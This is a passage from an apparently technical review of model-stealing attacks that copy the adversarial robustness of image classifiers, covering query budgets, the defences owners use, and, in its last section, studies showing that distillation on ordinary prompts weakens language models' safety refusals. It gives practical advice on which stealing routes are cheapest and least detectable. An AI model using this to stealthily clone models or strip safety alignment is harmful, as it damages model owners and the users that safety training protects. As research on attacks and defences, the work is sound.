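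Nobody appears to have tried this whole procedure against a robust victim. The ordinary copy would add its own mistakes to the victim's, and the final model would learn many of both. If the final model learned to repeat exactly the answers of a victim with 82.92% accuracy, its robust accuracy could not exceed 82.92%, however many images the thief collected.

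## Queries placed near the victim's decision boundary

Adversarial training of the copy assumes that the victim would give a slightly perturbed image the same label as the original. A thief can check this by sending the perturbed image too. That query is not clean, and the victim's answer covers a point where clean data don't determine the copy's output. Attacks of this kind have produced the most robust stolen models reported so far, but it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from these queries.

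### What the extra answer adds

In the earlier two-point example, every copy of the form $\operatorname{sign}(x_1+kx_2)$ agrees with the victim $\operatorname{sign}(x_1)$ at the clean points (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Suppose the thief has the copy with $k=10$ and wants it to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate. The worst such change to (1, 0) gives (0.9, −0.1), where the copy's score is −0.1. The thief sends this point to the victim, which answers "+". Any copy that fits the new answer must satisfy

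$$0.9-0.1k>0,\qquad\text{so } k<9.$$

A second query at (0.9, 0.1) also returns "+", which rules out every $k\le-9$. The distance from either clean point to the copy's boundary is $1/(1+|k|)$, which is now greater than 0.1 for every remaining copy. The two perturbed queries therefore guarantee robustness that could not be guaranteed by repeating the clean queries a million times.

An $\ell_\infty$ ball in 3,072 dimensions has $2^{3072}$ corners, so an attacker can't query them all. The attacks in this section use the current copy to choose which points to query. They compute a point where the copy is wrong or has low confidence, query the victim for its label, and train the copy on that label. This roughly imitates the counterexample oracle from learning theory.

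The victim's answer adds information only where it differs from the clean label. In the two-point example, a thief who knew the victim was robust could have assumed both "+" labels, and adversarial training would have ruled out the same copies without the extra queries. In *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, PGD perturbations computed on the finished robust copy changed the victim's answer from right to wrong on 24.59% of test images. For most images, then, the victim probably gives the label the thief would have assumed anyway.

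### Adversarial, uncertain and high-entropy examples

The three main kinds of perturbed query differ in what the thief tries to make the copy do.

| Query | Goal of the perturbation | Limit on pixel changes | Where it tends to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Raise the copy's loss as far as possible | 8/255 | Beyond the copy's boundary, in a wrong class |
| Uncertain example | Make the copy's probabilities for all classes equal | 8/255 | Towards the point where all classes meet |
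| High-entropy example | Maximize the entropy of the copy's probabilities | None | Along boundaries between a few similar classes |

Li and colleagues introduced uncertain examples. Let $p_i(x)$ be the copy's probability for class $i$. An input is a $\delta$-uncertain example if

$$\max_i p_i(x)-\min_i p_i(x)\le\delta.$$

If the copy splits its probability equally between cat and dog and gives the other eight classes almost nothing, the input lies on a decision boundary, but $\delta$ is still 0.5. It reaches 0 only when each of the ten classes has a probability of 0.1.

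*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* introduces high-entropy examples. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0.69 for the tie between cat and dog and 2.30 for an even split over ten classes. The paper argues that a copy needs to learn the whole boundary, and that the point where all classes meet is only a small part of it. In a two-dimensional illustration with four classes, uncertain examples collected at that point after a few steps, while high-entropy examples spread out along the boundaries.

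The two objectives are closer than this makes them sound. To construct uncertain examples, both papers minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's probabilities $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$. As they write it, with $p$ first, this divergence for $K$ classes is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)=\log K-H(p),$$

so minimizing it is the same as maximizing entropy. Without a limit on the perturbation, uncertain and high-entropy examples would be identical. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, does behave differently. Its gradient with respect to a class's logit is $p_i-1/K$, which raises every unlikely class by about the same amount, whereas entropy has almost no effect on classes with tiny probabilities. If the experiments used the reverse form, that would explain why the uncertain examples gathered where all the classes meet.

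An ablation in the same paper also suggests that the objective matters less than the limit. The researchers copied a robust CIFAR-10 victim into a MobileNetV2 using CIFAR-100 images. The copy's accuracy under PGD was 14.86% with uncertain examples and 18.98% with high-entropy examples. Starting from uncertain examples, changing only the objective raised this accuracy to 15.90%, while removing only the limit raised it to 18.26%. Clean accuracy stayed between 48% and 50% in all four cases.

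Most of the gain therefore came from letting the queries leave the perturbation ball. The victim's answers to these queries give information about its boundary further from any real image, where the clean label is no longer a safe guess for what the victim will answer.

### The BEST attack

Li and colleagues built their attack, Boundary Entropy Searching Thief (BEST), on uncertain examples. With victim $c$, copy $h$ and perturbation ball $B(x)$, its objective is

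$$\min_h\;L\big(h(\tilde x),\,c(\tilde x)\big),\qquad \tilde x=\arg\min_{x'\in B(x)}\Big(\max_i p_i(x')-\min_i p_i(x')\Big).$$

The second part moves a seed image to where the copy is least certain, and the first part trains the copy to give the victim's hard label there. These uncertain points move as the copy changes, so the thief has to generate and send new queries on every pass through the seed images.

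The main victim had 82.92% clean accuracy and 47.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues compared BEST with Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (Papernot and colleagues, 2017), in which the thief shifts each image along the copy's gradient and has the victim label the result. They also adapted three robust distillation methods to work with 5,000 images and hard labels: ARD, the adversarially robust distillation of Goldblum and colleagues, and two later variants, IAD and RSLAD.

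| Method | Clean / AutoAttack accuracy, most robust copy | Clean / AutoAttack accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian augmentation | 64.20% / 15.42% | 63.96% / 12.08% |
| ARD | 57.82% / 27.94% | 51.86% / 18.38% |
| IAD | 55.10% / 28.08% | 52.86% / 19.34% |
| RSLAD | 54.72% / 28.18% | 53.44% / 21.08% |
| BEST | 71.24% / 29.20% | 71.50% / 29.12% |

At the end of training, BEST is well ahead of the distillation methods on both measures. But a thief can keep an earlier version of the copy, and if we compare the most robust version from each method, BEST leads by only about one point under AutoAttack.

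That small lead in robustness doesn't hold for other networks. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with four victims, each copied into a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet. In seven of the eight combinations, at least one distillation method working from hard labels produced a more robust copy than BEST did, by between 0.6 and 2.3 points under AutoAttack, but with clean accuracy 12 to 18 points lower. BEST reliably gives much better clean accuracy at about the same robustness, and its copies don't deteriorate if training runs too long.

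Jacobian augmentation shows why the choice of test matters. Its most robust VGG copy had 32.06% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 27.54% for BEST. Under AutoAttack, which found many adversarial examples that PGD had missed, its accuracy was 17.36%, compared with 26.76% for BEST.

Updating the perturbations as the copy changes also matters. CloudLeak, another earlier attack, computes adversarial examples once, on a separate model, and sends them to the victim. In tests by Li and colleagues, it produced copies with about the same clean and robust accuracy as clean queries did. A perturbation computed for another model may not move a query near the current copy's boundary.

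Li and colleagues explain the weakness of adversarial examples differently, writing that these images contain "robust features" that lower clean accuracy and cause overfitting. They describe these features as high confidence in the correct label. They cite Ilyas and colleagues for the concept, but a feature's usefulness in that work depends on the whole distribution of images, so a single image's confidence score can't establish it. A simpler possibility is that the copy has to change less to fit uncertain examples. It only has to choose between nearly tied labels, whereas an adversarial example often requires it to reverse a confident answer.

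The stability of BEST also depends on random alterations to the seed images, such as flips and rotations. Without them, the copy's accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 21.02% and fell to 18.46% by the end of training, so uncertain examples alone evidently don't prevent overfitting.

### Where the robustness comes from

Li and colleagues also ran BEST against an ordinary victim. The copy inherited the victim's clean accuracy and its lack of robustness under PGD. They conclude that the robustness of their other copies came from the victim, not the uncertain examples.

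This control separates BEST from local adversarial training, in which an ordinary victim can supply good labels. BEST trains the copy to repeat the victim's answers within the perturbation ball, where an ordinary victim often changes its answer but a robust one mostly gives the clean label. With a robust victim, BEST is therefore fairly close to adversarial training, which may be why the two gave almost the same accuracy under PGD.

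A more robust victim did not always lead to a more robust copy. The adversarially trained wide ResNet had 50.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points more than the ResNet-18 victim, but its most robust ResNet-18 copy had 25.72%, compared with 29.20% for the most robust copy of the ResNet-18 victim. Distillation from clean images had a similar problem with wide ResNet teachers, where the likely cause was the teacher's scores on its own training images. That can't explain the result here, because BEST uses hard labels on images the victim had not seen.

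### How many queries BEST needs

The most robust BEST copy took about 100 passes over the 5,000 seed images, or 500,000 queries, which is half the maximum budget. Li and colleagues also shortened the attack to 80 passes, or 400,000 queries, by lowering the learning rate earlier. The resulting copy had 68.50% clean accuracy and 26.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, both about three points lower than with 500,000 queries.

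BEST uses roughly 100 times as many queries as the combination of clean queries and local adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is about eight points higher, but its accuracy under PGD is no higher. Whether BEST is worthwhile depends on the price of queries and whether the thief can get more images.

More images would also help BEST. The table shows the most robust copies Li and colleagues made from different sets of seed images. STL-10 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10.

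| Seed images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 71.24% | 29.20% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 from CIFAR-100 | 73.30% | 32.72% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 from STL-10 | 74.46% | 33.50% |
| STL-10 only | 63.48% | 22.26% |
| CIFAR-100 only | 59.82% | 19.96% |
| SVHN only | 40.36% | 15.10% |

Adding 5,000 images from another collection raised accuracy under AutoAttack by three or four points, even though many of the CIFAR-100 images show objects the victim has no class for. The larger sets also doubled the number of queries per pass, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more images from that of more queries.

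### Stealing robustness without any real images

Li and colleagues also tried existing data-free attacks, in which the thief generates all the query images, and found that they did not copy robustness well. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* later reported better results than BEST without using any real photographs.

The attack alternates between two stages. In the first, a generator network produces a batch of images that the copy assigns to chosen classes. The generator has to learn from the copy because a victim that returns only hard labels provides no gradients. Another term in the generator's loss rewards batches that cover all the classes evenly. In the second stage, the attacker draws images from everything generated so far, turns them into high-entropy examples, and trains the copy on the victim's hard labels for them. Keeping the old images prevents the copy from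 forgetting what it learned earlier.

On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 77.86% clean accuracy and 39.51% under AutoAttack, 4.71 and 8.40 points below its victim. On CIFAR-100, it reached 51.94% and 19.30%, about 5 and 7.5 points below its victim. Copies that used other networks were also fairly robust on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under AutoAttack of 33.19% for a MobileNetV2 and 40.33% for a wide ResNet.

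The attack's default budget is 38.4 million queries (300 rounds × 500 training steps × 256 images), about 77 times as many as the most robust BEST copy needed. The generator makes one batch of 256 images per round, so the queries come from 76,800 generated images, each used about 500 times on average. Although the thief has no photographs, the copy is trained on 15 times as many distinct images as in the main BEST experiments.

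Data-free attacks that aim only at accuracy also need many queries. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) allows 20 million queries for a CIFAR-10 victim and 2 million for an SVHN victim. By this comparison, copying robustness as well takes roughly twice as many queries, and the lack of data may account for most of the 38.4 million. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* had already shown that a thief could copy accuracy from hard labels without the original training data. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce the number of queries in the same setting, again to copy the victim's behavior on ordinary inputs.

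### Separating the type of query from everything else

The data-free attack beat BEST by about 10 points under AutoAttack, but it used a different kind of query, many more queries, more distinct images and a different training schedule. Such differences are common. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of published attacks on image classifiers can be fairly compared, because they assume different data, outputs and query budgets. They also note that earlier work had overlooked the advantage of starting from a pre-trained network. The measures of success in their survey are accuracy, fidelity and the transfer of adversarial examples, so there is even less basis for comparing robustness.

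Comparisons within a single paper are more informative. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* tested four ways of querying and training, first on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and then on generated images. The victim was a robust ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and the copy used the same architecture.

| Method | Clean / PGD accuracy, CIFAR-100 images | Clean / PGD accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|
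| Clean queries and adversarial training | 34.22% / 22.58% | 36.15% / 11.87% |
| Adversarial examples | 34.76% / 20.32% | 67.78% / 28.20% |
| Uncertain examples | 43.98% / 15.78% | 74.24% / 35.00% |
| High-entropy examples | 49.38% / 19.60% | 77.86% / 40.07% |

On CIFAR-100 images, clean queries with adversarial training produced the most robust copy, and uncertain examples produced the least robust. The paper favours high-entropy examples because they had the highest average of clean and robust accuracy, but a thief who cared mainly about robustness would choose adversarial training instead. On generated images, high-entropy examples were best on both measures, and adversarial training was far behind.

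The first two rows come closest to directly testing whether the victim's extra labels help. In both, the thief perturbs each image with PGD to fool the copy, but the thief asks the victim to label the perturbed image only in the second. With CIFAR-100 images, asking for these labels raised clean accuracy by half a point and lowered accuracy under PGD by more than two points. The results were nearly the same with a MobileNetV2 copy. The extra labels therefore helped very little on real images, and the better clean accuracy of the other two methods must come mostly from where they place their queries.

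With generated images, asking the victim raised clean accuracy from 36.15% to 67.78% and accuracy under PGD from 11.87% to 28.20%. One possible reason is that a generated image may already lie close to one of the victim's boundaries, so a small perturbation can easily change its label. The differences may also build up over time because the generator learns from the copy, so a method that trains a better copy early on gets better images later. The figures for generated images therefore measure the whole attack, including differences in image quality between rows.

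Tests with smaller query budgets help separate the effect of the kind of query from that of the number of queries. The researchers halved the budget to 19.2 million in three ways.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (38.4 million queries) | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Half the batch size | 75.79% | 36.42% |
| Half the training steps per round | 74.07% | 35.19% |
| Half the rounds | 73.81% | 34.73% |

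With the full budget, uncertain examples gave 74.24% accuracy on clean inputs and 34.41% under AutoAttack. High-entropy examples did about as well with half as many queries. This is fairly good evidence that the kind of query matters in this attack, though some of the advantage probably comes from removing the limit on pixel changes, as in the MobileNetV2 test.

Part of the loss from a smaller budget may come from shorter training. Halving the batch size leaves the number of weight updates at 150,000, while the other two changes cut it to 75,000 and caused a larger loss. Halving the batch size also halves the number of generated images, so distinct images seem to matter less at this scale than they do for a thief with only 5,000. Doubling the batch size brought almost no improvement, which suggests that the attack was close to its limit.

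The strongest evidence for BEST is still the earlier comparison with clean queries, which used the same seed images and allowed the same number of queries. But that comparison changes two things at once, because the thief both trains the copy at uncertain points and gets the victim's answers there.

Someone could separate these by training the copy on the same uncertain examples with the victim's clean labels, which would take only 5,000 queries. If the copy were just as robust, the other 495,000 queries would have been unnecessary. The experiment with an ordinary victim doesn't settle this, because it shows only that bad answers at those points can prevent robustness.

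### Later attacks and certified defences

There has been little further work on stealing robustness. *DT-DFRS* proposes a data-free attack that also uses hard labels and adds a second teacher to guide the copy. It reports improving on its baseline by 3.41% on CIFAR-10 and 3.13% on CIFAR-100. Halving the query budget in the earlier attack made about as large a difference, so a fair comparison would need to hold the budget fixed.

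*FERD* reports that in data-free robust distillation, the student can be much more robust on some classes than on others, even when the generated data contain equal numbers of images from every class. A thief who generates images evenly across classes could easily have the same problem, so an overall figure such as 39.51% could hide classes on which the copy has little robustness.

All the robust victims so far owe their robustness to adversarial training, which comes with no guarantee. Certified defences provide one. Randomized smoothing, the best-known method for larger networks, adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ to an input many times and returns the class that the underlying classifier $f$ chooses most often. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ and the next has $p_B$, no change with a Euclidean length below

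$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big]$$

can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about 0.32.

*Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) showed that a student can learn certified robustness by matching a teacher's probabilities on training images with added Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the teacher was certifiably robust on 57.42% of test images at a radius of 0.5, and three students with newer architectures were certifiably robust on between 58.26% and 59.36%. Training was about eight times faster than with a leading method for certified robustness.

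Random noise worked here, although it did almost nothing for Li and colleagues' clean-query copies. This is probably mainly because smoothing depends on a classifier's average behavior under random noise, which random samples measure directly, and not on the worst point in the ball. The experiments also differ in that the students here had the full training set and much stronger noise.

The method assumes more access than a thief would normally have. Training the student requires the underlying classifier's scores for individual noisy images, whereas a deployed smoothed classifier would return only the result of the vote. Matching those scores also takes 10 million teacher outputs, over 200 passes through the 50,000 training images. A thief who copied such a model could check the copy's robustness without querying the victim, because the certified radius depends only on the copy's own outputs.

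Vaishnavi and colleagues report that their method remains effective on ImageNet, which has much larger images and 1,000 classes. No one appears to have published a query attack that copies certified robustness, or any kind of robustness at ImageNet's image size. Li and colleagues note that training a generator becomes much more demanding with high-resolution images, and the data-free attack already needs tens of millions of queries for 32 × 32 pixel images.

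## What the limits mean for attackers and model owners

Attacks near the decision boundary are worth the extra effort only if the thief needs robustness. A thief who sends clean queries and trains the copy normally still gets an accurate classifier, often with far fewer queries.

### An accurate copy that is easy to fool

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers using only hard labels and at most 45,000 queries. The table shows the accuracy of their ResNet-18 copies of a ResNet-34 victim, which had 93.61% accuracy. The copies started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. CINIC-10 is another collection of photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

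| Source of the query images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's training images | 82.31% | 89.11% | 95.29% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.32% | 82.19% | 89.43% |
| An image generator | 66.06% | 69.44% | 77.10% |

With 45,000 of the victim's own training images, the copy was more accurate than the victim, probably because the copy was pre-trained. These victims were not hardened, but Li and colleagues also copied a robust victim with clean queries, and their copies came within nine points of its accuracy.

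A thief could deploy such a copy, but others could then fool it fairly easily. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran 13 attacks that don't need the target's weights against two ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Most of these attacks compute perturbations on a different network, called a surrogate, and then apply them to the target. With pixel changes of at most 4/255, one of these, LGV, fooled the ordinary classifier on 90.11% of images, using a surrogate built from a public network. No attack fooled the robust classifier on more than 17%.

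A clean-query copy probably behaves more like the ordinary classifier, though nobody seems to have run these attacks on a stolen model. Vulnerability to them would hardly matter for sorting holiday photos, but it could make the copy useless for approving payments by face recognition.

### Are robust victims easier to copy?

*Careful What You Wish For* reports that hardening a victim model makes its accuracy easier to steal. For SVHN, the experimenters copied one ordinary classifier and eight hardened ones, which differed in the size of their training perturbations and the method used to compute them.

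| Queries | Copy of the ordinary victim | Copies of hardened victims, average | Copies of hardened victims, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.17% | 61.9% | 59.36% to 65.39% |
| 25,000 | 71.65% | 75.1% | 72.08% to 78.12% |
| 50,000 | 84.29% | 85.6% | 84.07% to 86.76% |

The attacker's advantage from copying a hardened victim shrinks as the number of queries grows. At 50,000 queries, the copy of one hardened victim was slightly worse than the copy of the ordinary victim. Based on interpolation between the query budgets, an attacker needs about 22,400 queries against the average hardened victim to match the accuracy that 25,000 queries give against the ordinary one.

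The paper's headline figures are larger, at up to 1.2 times the accuracy with less than three quarters of the queries, but these are best cases. The largest ratio in the SVHN results is 1.14. Two of the eight hardened victims have identical figures at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a copying error.

The advantage probably does not extend to victims with standard adversarial training, because they usually lose some clean accuracy and these victims had not. Oliynyk and colleagues found that less accurate victims are harder to copy faithfully. When they used the victim's own architecture and training images, a copy's rate of agreement with its victim on test images never exceeded the victim's accuracy. This is because copies learn a victim's correct answers much better than its mistakes. One copy matched 98% of a ResNet-34 victim's correct answers but only 21% of its wrong ones.

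A robust victim's mistakes may be easier to learn. Li and colleagues' hard-label copy agreed with its victim on 81.58% of test images but was right on only 74.12%, so the two must have given the same wrong answer on at least 7.46%. Since the victim was wrong on about 17%, the copy reproduced at least 44% of its mistakes after training on only 5,000 images. Distillation experiments suggest that a robust teacher's mistakes help make its student robust, but this copy was fragile despite learning many of them.

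### The copy as a tool for attacking the victim

Some thieves want a copy only as a surrogate for attacking the victim. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* measured how often 20-step PGD perturbations computed on various models fooled a robust CIFAR-10 victim.

| Model used to compute the perturbations | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 13.54% | 31.25% | 49.02% |
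| Stolen copy with robustness | 10.54% | 24.59% | 39.25% |
| Independent model, adversarially trained on the victim's data | 10.27% | 24.33% | 40.44% |
| Stolen copy without robustness | 6.11% | 14.52% | 23.93% |

The copy in the last row was made with the method from *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, which is designed only for accuracy. The method uses generated images, so this copy is only a rough substitute for a clean-query copy. It was about 60% as effective as the robust copy.

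The independent model did about as well as the robust copy, although its trainer never queried the victim. An attacker who already has the victim's training data, or something close to it, therefore gains almost nothing by stealing the model first. The surrogate's robustness seems to be what matters, whether or not the surrogate is a copy.

Djilani and colleagues found the same on ImageNet. They repeated their attacks with ordinary and with robust surrogates, again allowing pixel changes of at most 4/255. The table shows two of the attacks: GHOST, which uses one surrogate, and BASES, which combines several and adjusts each one's weight in the ensemble according to the target's outputs. Swin-L, a large vision transformer, was the most robust single model they tested.

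| Attack | Target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST | Robust Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES | Robust Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Robust surrogates raised the success rate against robust targets by an average of about 6.4 percentage points, but lowered it against the ordinary target by about 35. The gain for BASES may be somewhat inflated, because one of its robust surrogates was a smaller Swin model that the same researchers had trained in the same way as the target. GHOST used a convolutional surrogate, so similar architecture can't explain its gain.

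Djilani and colleagues also compared the models' gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. A perturbation that follows a robust surrogate's gradient is therefore more likely to work against a robust target than one that follows an ordinary surrogate's.

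An attacker may do better without a surrogate than with a fragile one. The Square attack queries the target directly and uses its scores to improve a perturbation step by step. It fooled Swin-L on 8.65% of images, more than any attack built on ordinary surrogates. SignFlip, which needs only hard labels, fooled it on 1.65%. A clean-query copy is therefore probably a poor tool for attacking a robust target that returns scores, though these experiments did not use stolen surrogates.

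### What robustness costs a thief

The next table compares ways to obtain a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first row gives figures for the copy at the end of training. The other rows give figures for each method's most robust copy, where the experimenters recorded one.

| Route | Images the trainer must own | Queries | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries, ordinary training | 5,000 | Up to 1 million | 3.22% |
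| Clean queries, adversarial training | 5,000 | 5,000 | 30.38% |
| Boundary queries (BEST) | 5,000 | 500,000 | 29.88% |
| Generated images | None | 38.4 million | 40.07% |
| Honest adversarial training | 50,000 with labels | None | 51.31% |

Li and colleagues cite a free allowance of 5,000 images a month. At that rate, a single account could make all the queries for the second route in one month, but it would need 100 months for the boundary queries and 7,680 months for the generated images. A thief using either of those methods would have to open many accounts or pay.

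The attack with generated images does not save computation either. It uses 10 gradient steps to build each of its 38.4 million queries. An owner who makes 200 passes of 10-step adversarial training over 50,000 images computes 10 million perturbations, about a quarter of the number of queries.

If a public robust model already performs the task, downloading it is better than any of these attacks. Djilani and colleagues took nine robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, with robust accuracies at 4/255 ranging from 25.32% for a ResNet-18 to 59.56% for Swin-L. Even when the victim's classes are different, an attacker might start from such a model. None of the stealing experiments described so far started from a robust public network, so it is unknown how much of its robustness would remain after training on the victim's answers.

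Stealing robustness therefore makes most sense when the victim performs a task that no public dataset or model covers, such as finding defects in one manufacturer's parts. A thief with a few thousand suitable photographs and no labels should probably start with clean queries and adversarial training. BEST is worth considering if queries are cheap and the thief also wants higher clean accuracy. A thief with no suitable images would have to generate them and send tens of millions of queries without the owner blocking them.

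The published experiments don't test this kind of private task. They steal CIFAR classifiers, for which labelled images and robust models are freely available.

### What owners can do

In their survey of model stealing, Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, perturbed outputs and limited access among the protections available to an online service, and note that protection often reduces service quality. The table assesses how three common measures affect each route to a robust copy.

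| Route to robustness | Hard labels only | Perturbed scores | Watching for unnatural queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching scores on clean images | Mostly closes it | Weakens it | Leaves it open |
| Clean labels and adversarial training | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Boundary queries near real images | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | May detect it |
| Generated images | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Has the best chance of detecting it |

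Hard labels hide the detailed scores that allowed some distilled students to become robust from clean images alone. They also make the thief's copy somewhat less accurate. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) copied ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers by sending them images from Tiny-ImageNet. The victims carried watermarks, which are hidden behaviours that help an owner recognise a stolen copy. With four earlier kinds of watermark, copies trained only on the top class reached 80% to 83% accuracy, four to six points lower than copies trained on the scores. Hard labels also rule out attacks such as Square, but they deprive honest customers of a measure of confidence.

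An owner who wants to keep returning scores can add small errors to them. If these errors never change the top class, the thief can use only that class, and Li and colleagues point out that BEST gets around such defences this way. A thief who needs the scores can try to recover them by querying several altered versions of an image and averaging the answers. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 answers reduces them to a quarter but takes 16 times as many queries.

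Larger errors would make it harder for the thief to match scores. When Seguin and colleagues shuffled the scores of all classes below the top one, their student's robustness fell by more than half. But honest customers would receive the same shuffled scores.

*Careful What You Wish For* describes several ways to monitor queries. An owner can train a substitute model on a customer's queries to estimate how much the customer has learned, test whether successive queries deviate from a bell-shaped distribution, or look for large numbers of images unlike the service's usual inputs. These methods miss some attacks and need extra computation.

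Generated images are the most likely to stand out, especially when the thief changes their pixels without limit. The queries in BEST stay within 8/255 of a real photograph, but the thief sends about 100 altered versions of each one, which an owner might notice. By contrast, 5,000 ordinary photographs sent once each look like a normal customer's traffic, so the method that needs the fewest queries to make a robust copy is also the hardest to detect.

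A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it may help the owner to prove it. Neural Honeytrace shifts the victim's scores towards a chosen class when a query resembles a secret set of trigger images, and sometimes changes the label outright. The closer the resemblance, the more often it does so. A copy trained on many such answers should then tend to put the triggers in the chosen class. For a success rate $d$ on trigger images, Xu and colleagues estimate that the owner must send the suspected copy

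$$N=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

queries, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the accepted rates of false accusations and missed thefts, and the $z$ values come from the standard normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 47.8% for a copy trained on hard labels. With $\alpha=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.01$, the owner would need about 340 queries. None of the thieves in these tests trained the copy adversarially, so it isn't clear that the watermark would survive the route that the other defences leave open.

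### Language models distilled on ordinary prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users can try to get around this training with adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks. Two recent studies measured what happens to a student model's safety when the student learns from a teacher's answers to ordinary prompts.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They made a copy by training LLaMA-3 8B, a general model, on 25,000 of the answers, at a cost of about $12. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the copy gave unsafe answers to 86%, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B and 46% for LLaMA-3 8B before the training. On 5,000 automatically generated prompts, the rates were 65.28% for the copy, 48.88% for Meditron-7B and 47.66% for LLaMA-3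 8B before the training.

The experiment is weak evidence that a copy loses its teacher's resistance, because the teacher had little resistance to lose. The copy was also not very close to its teacher. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the untouched LLaMA-3's answers to harmless questions were closer to the teacher's than the copy's were. The safety figures are also hard to reconcile, since the paper reports that the teacher refused all but 14% of the 50 prompts but answered 66% unsafely.

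In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took student models that already had safety training and trained them further on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, giving equal weight to the dataset's reference answers and a larger teacher's probabilities. They did this with and without the chat markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

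| Student | Before training | Distilled without chat markers | Distilled with chat markers | Reference answers only, with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% | 22.50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% | 13.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% | 31.94% |

Distillation with chat markers made all three students easier to misuse, but so did training on the reference answers without a teacher. For Qwen, using a teacher made almost no difference. At least part of the damage therefore seems to come from further training on harmless material, which can weaken a student's existing refusals.

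Budathoki and colleagues' results cast doubt on their conclusion that the format used for the student is the main cause. When the Llama student used chat markers and its teacher did not, the success rate was 13.44%, compared with 29.81% when neither used them.

Training on a teacher's probabilities may also harm a student's safety more than training on its text alone. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) cites experiments in which distillation from a teacher's logits damaged safety about 50% more than distillation from its written answers. In image classification, by contrast, the teacher's scores allowed some students to inherit robustness.

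Language models are only loosely comparable to image classifiers, because a harmful request is usually not a tiny variation on a harmless one. An image keeps the same correct label throughout the perturbation ball, but the correct response to a request changes from answering to refusing when the request becomes harmful. A student can't learn which questions to refuse from a teacher's helpful answer to a question about medicine, so local adversarial training would need examples of refusals from another source.
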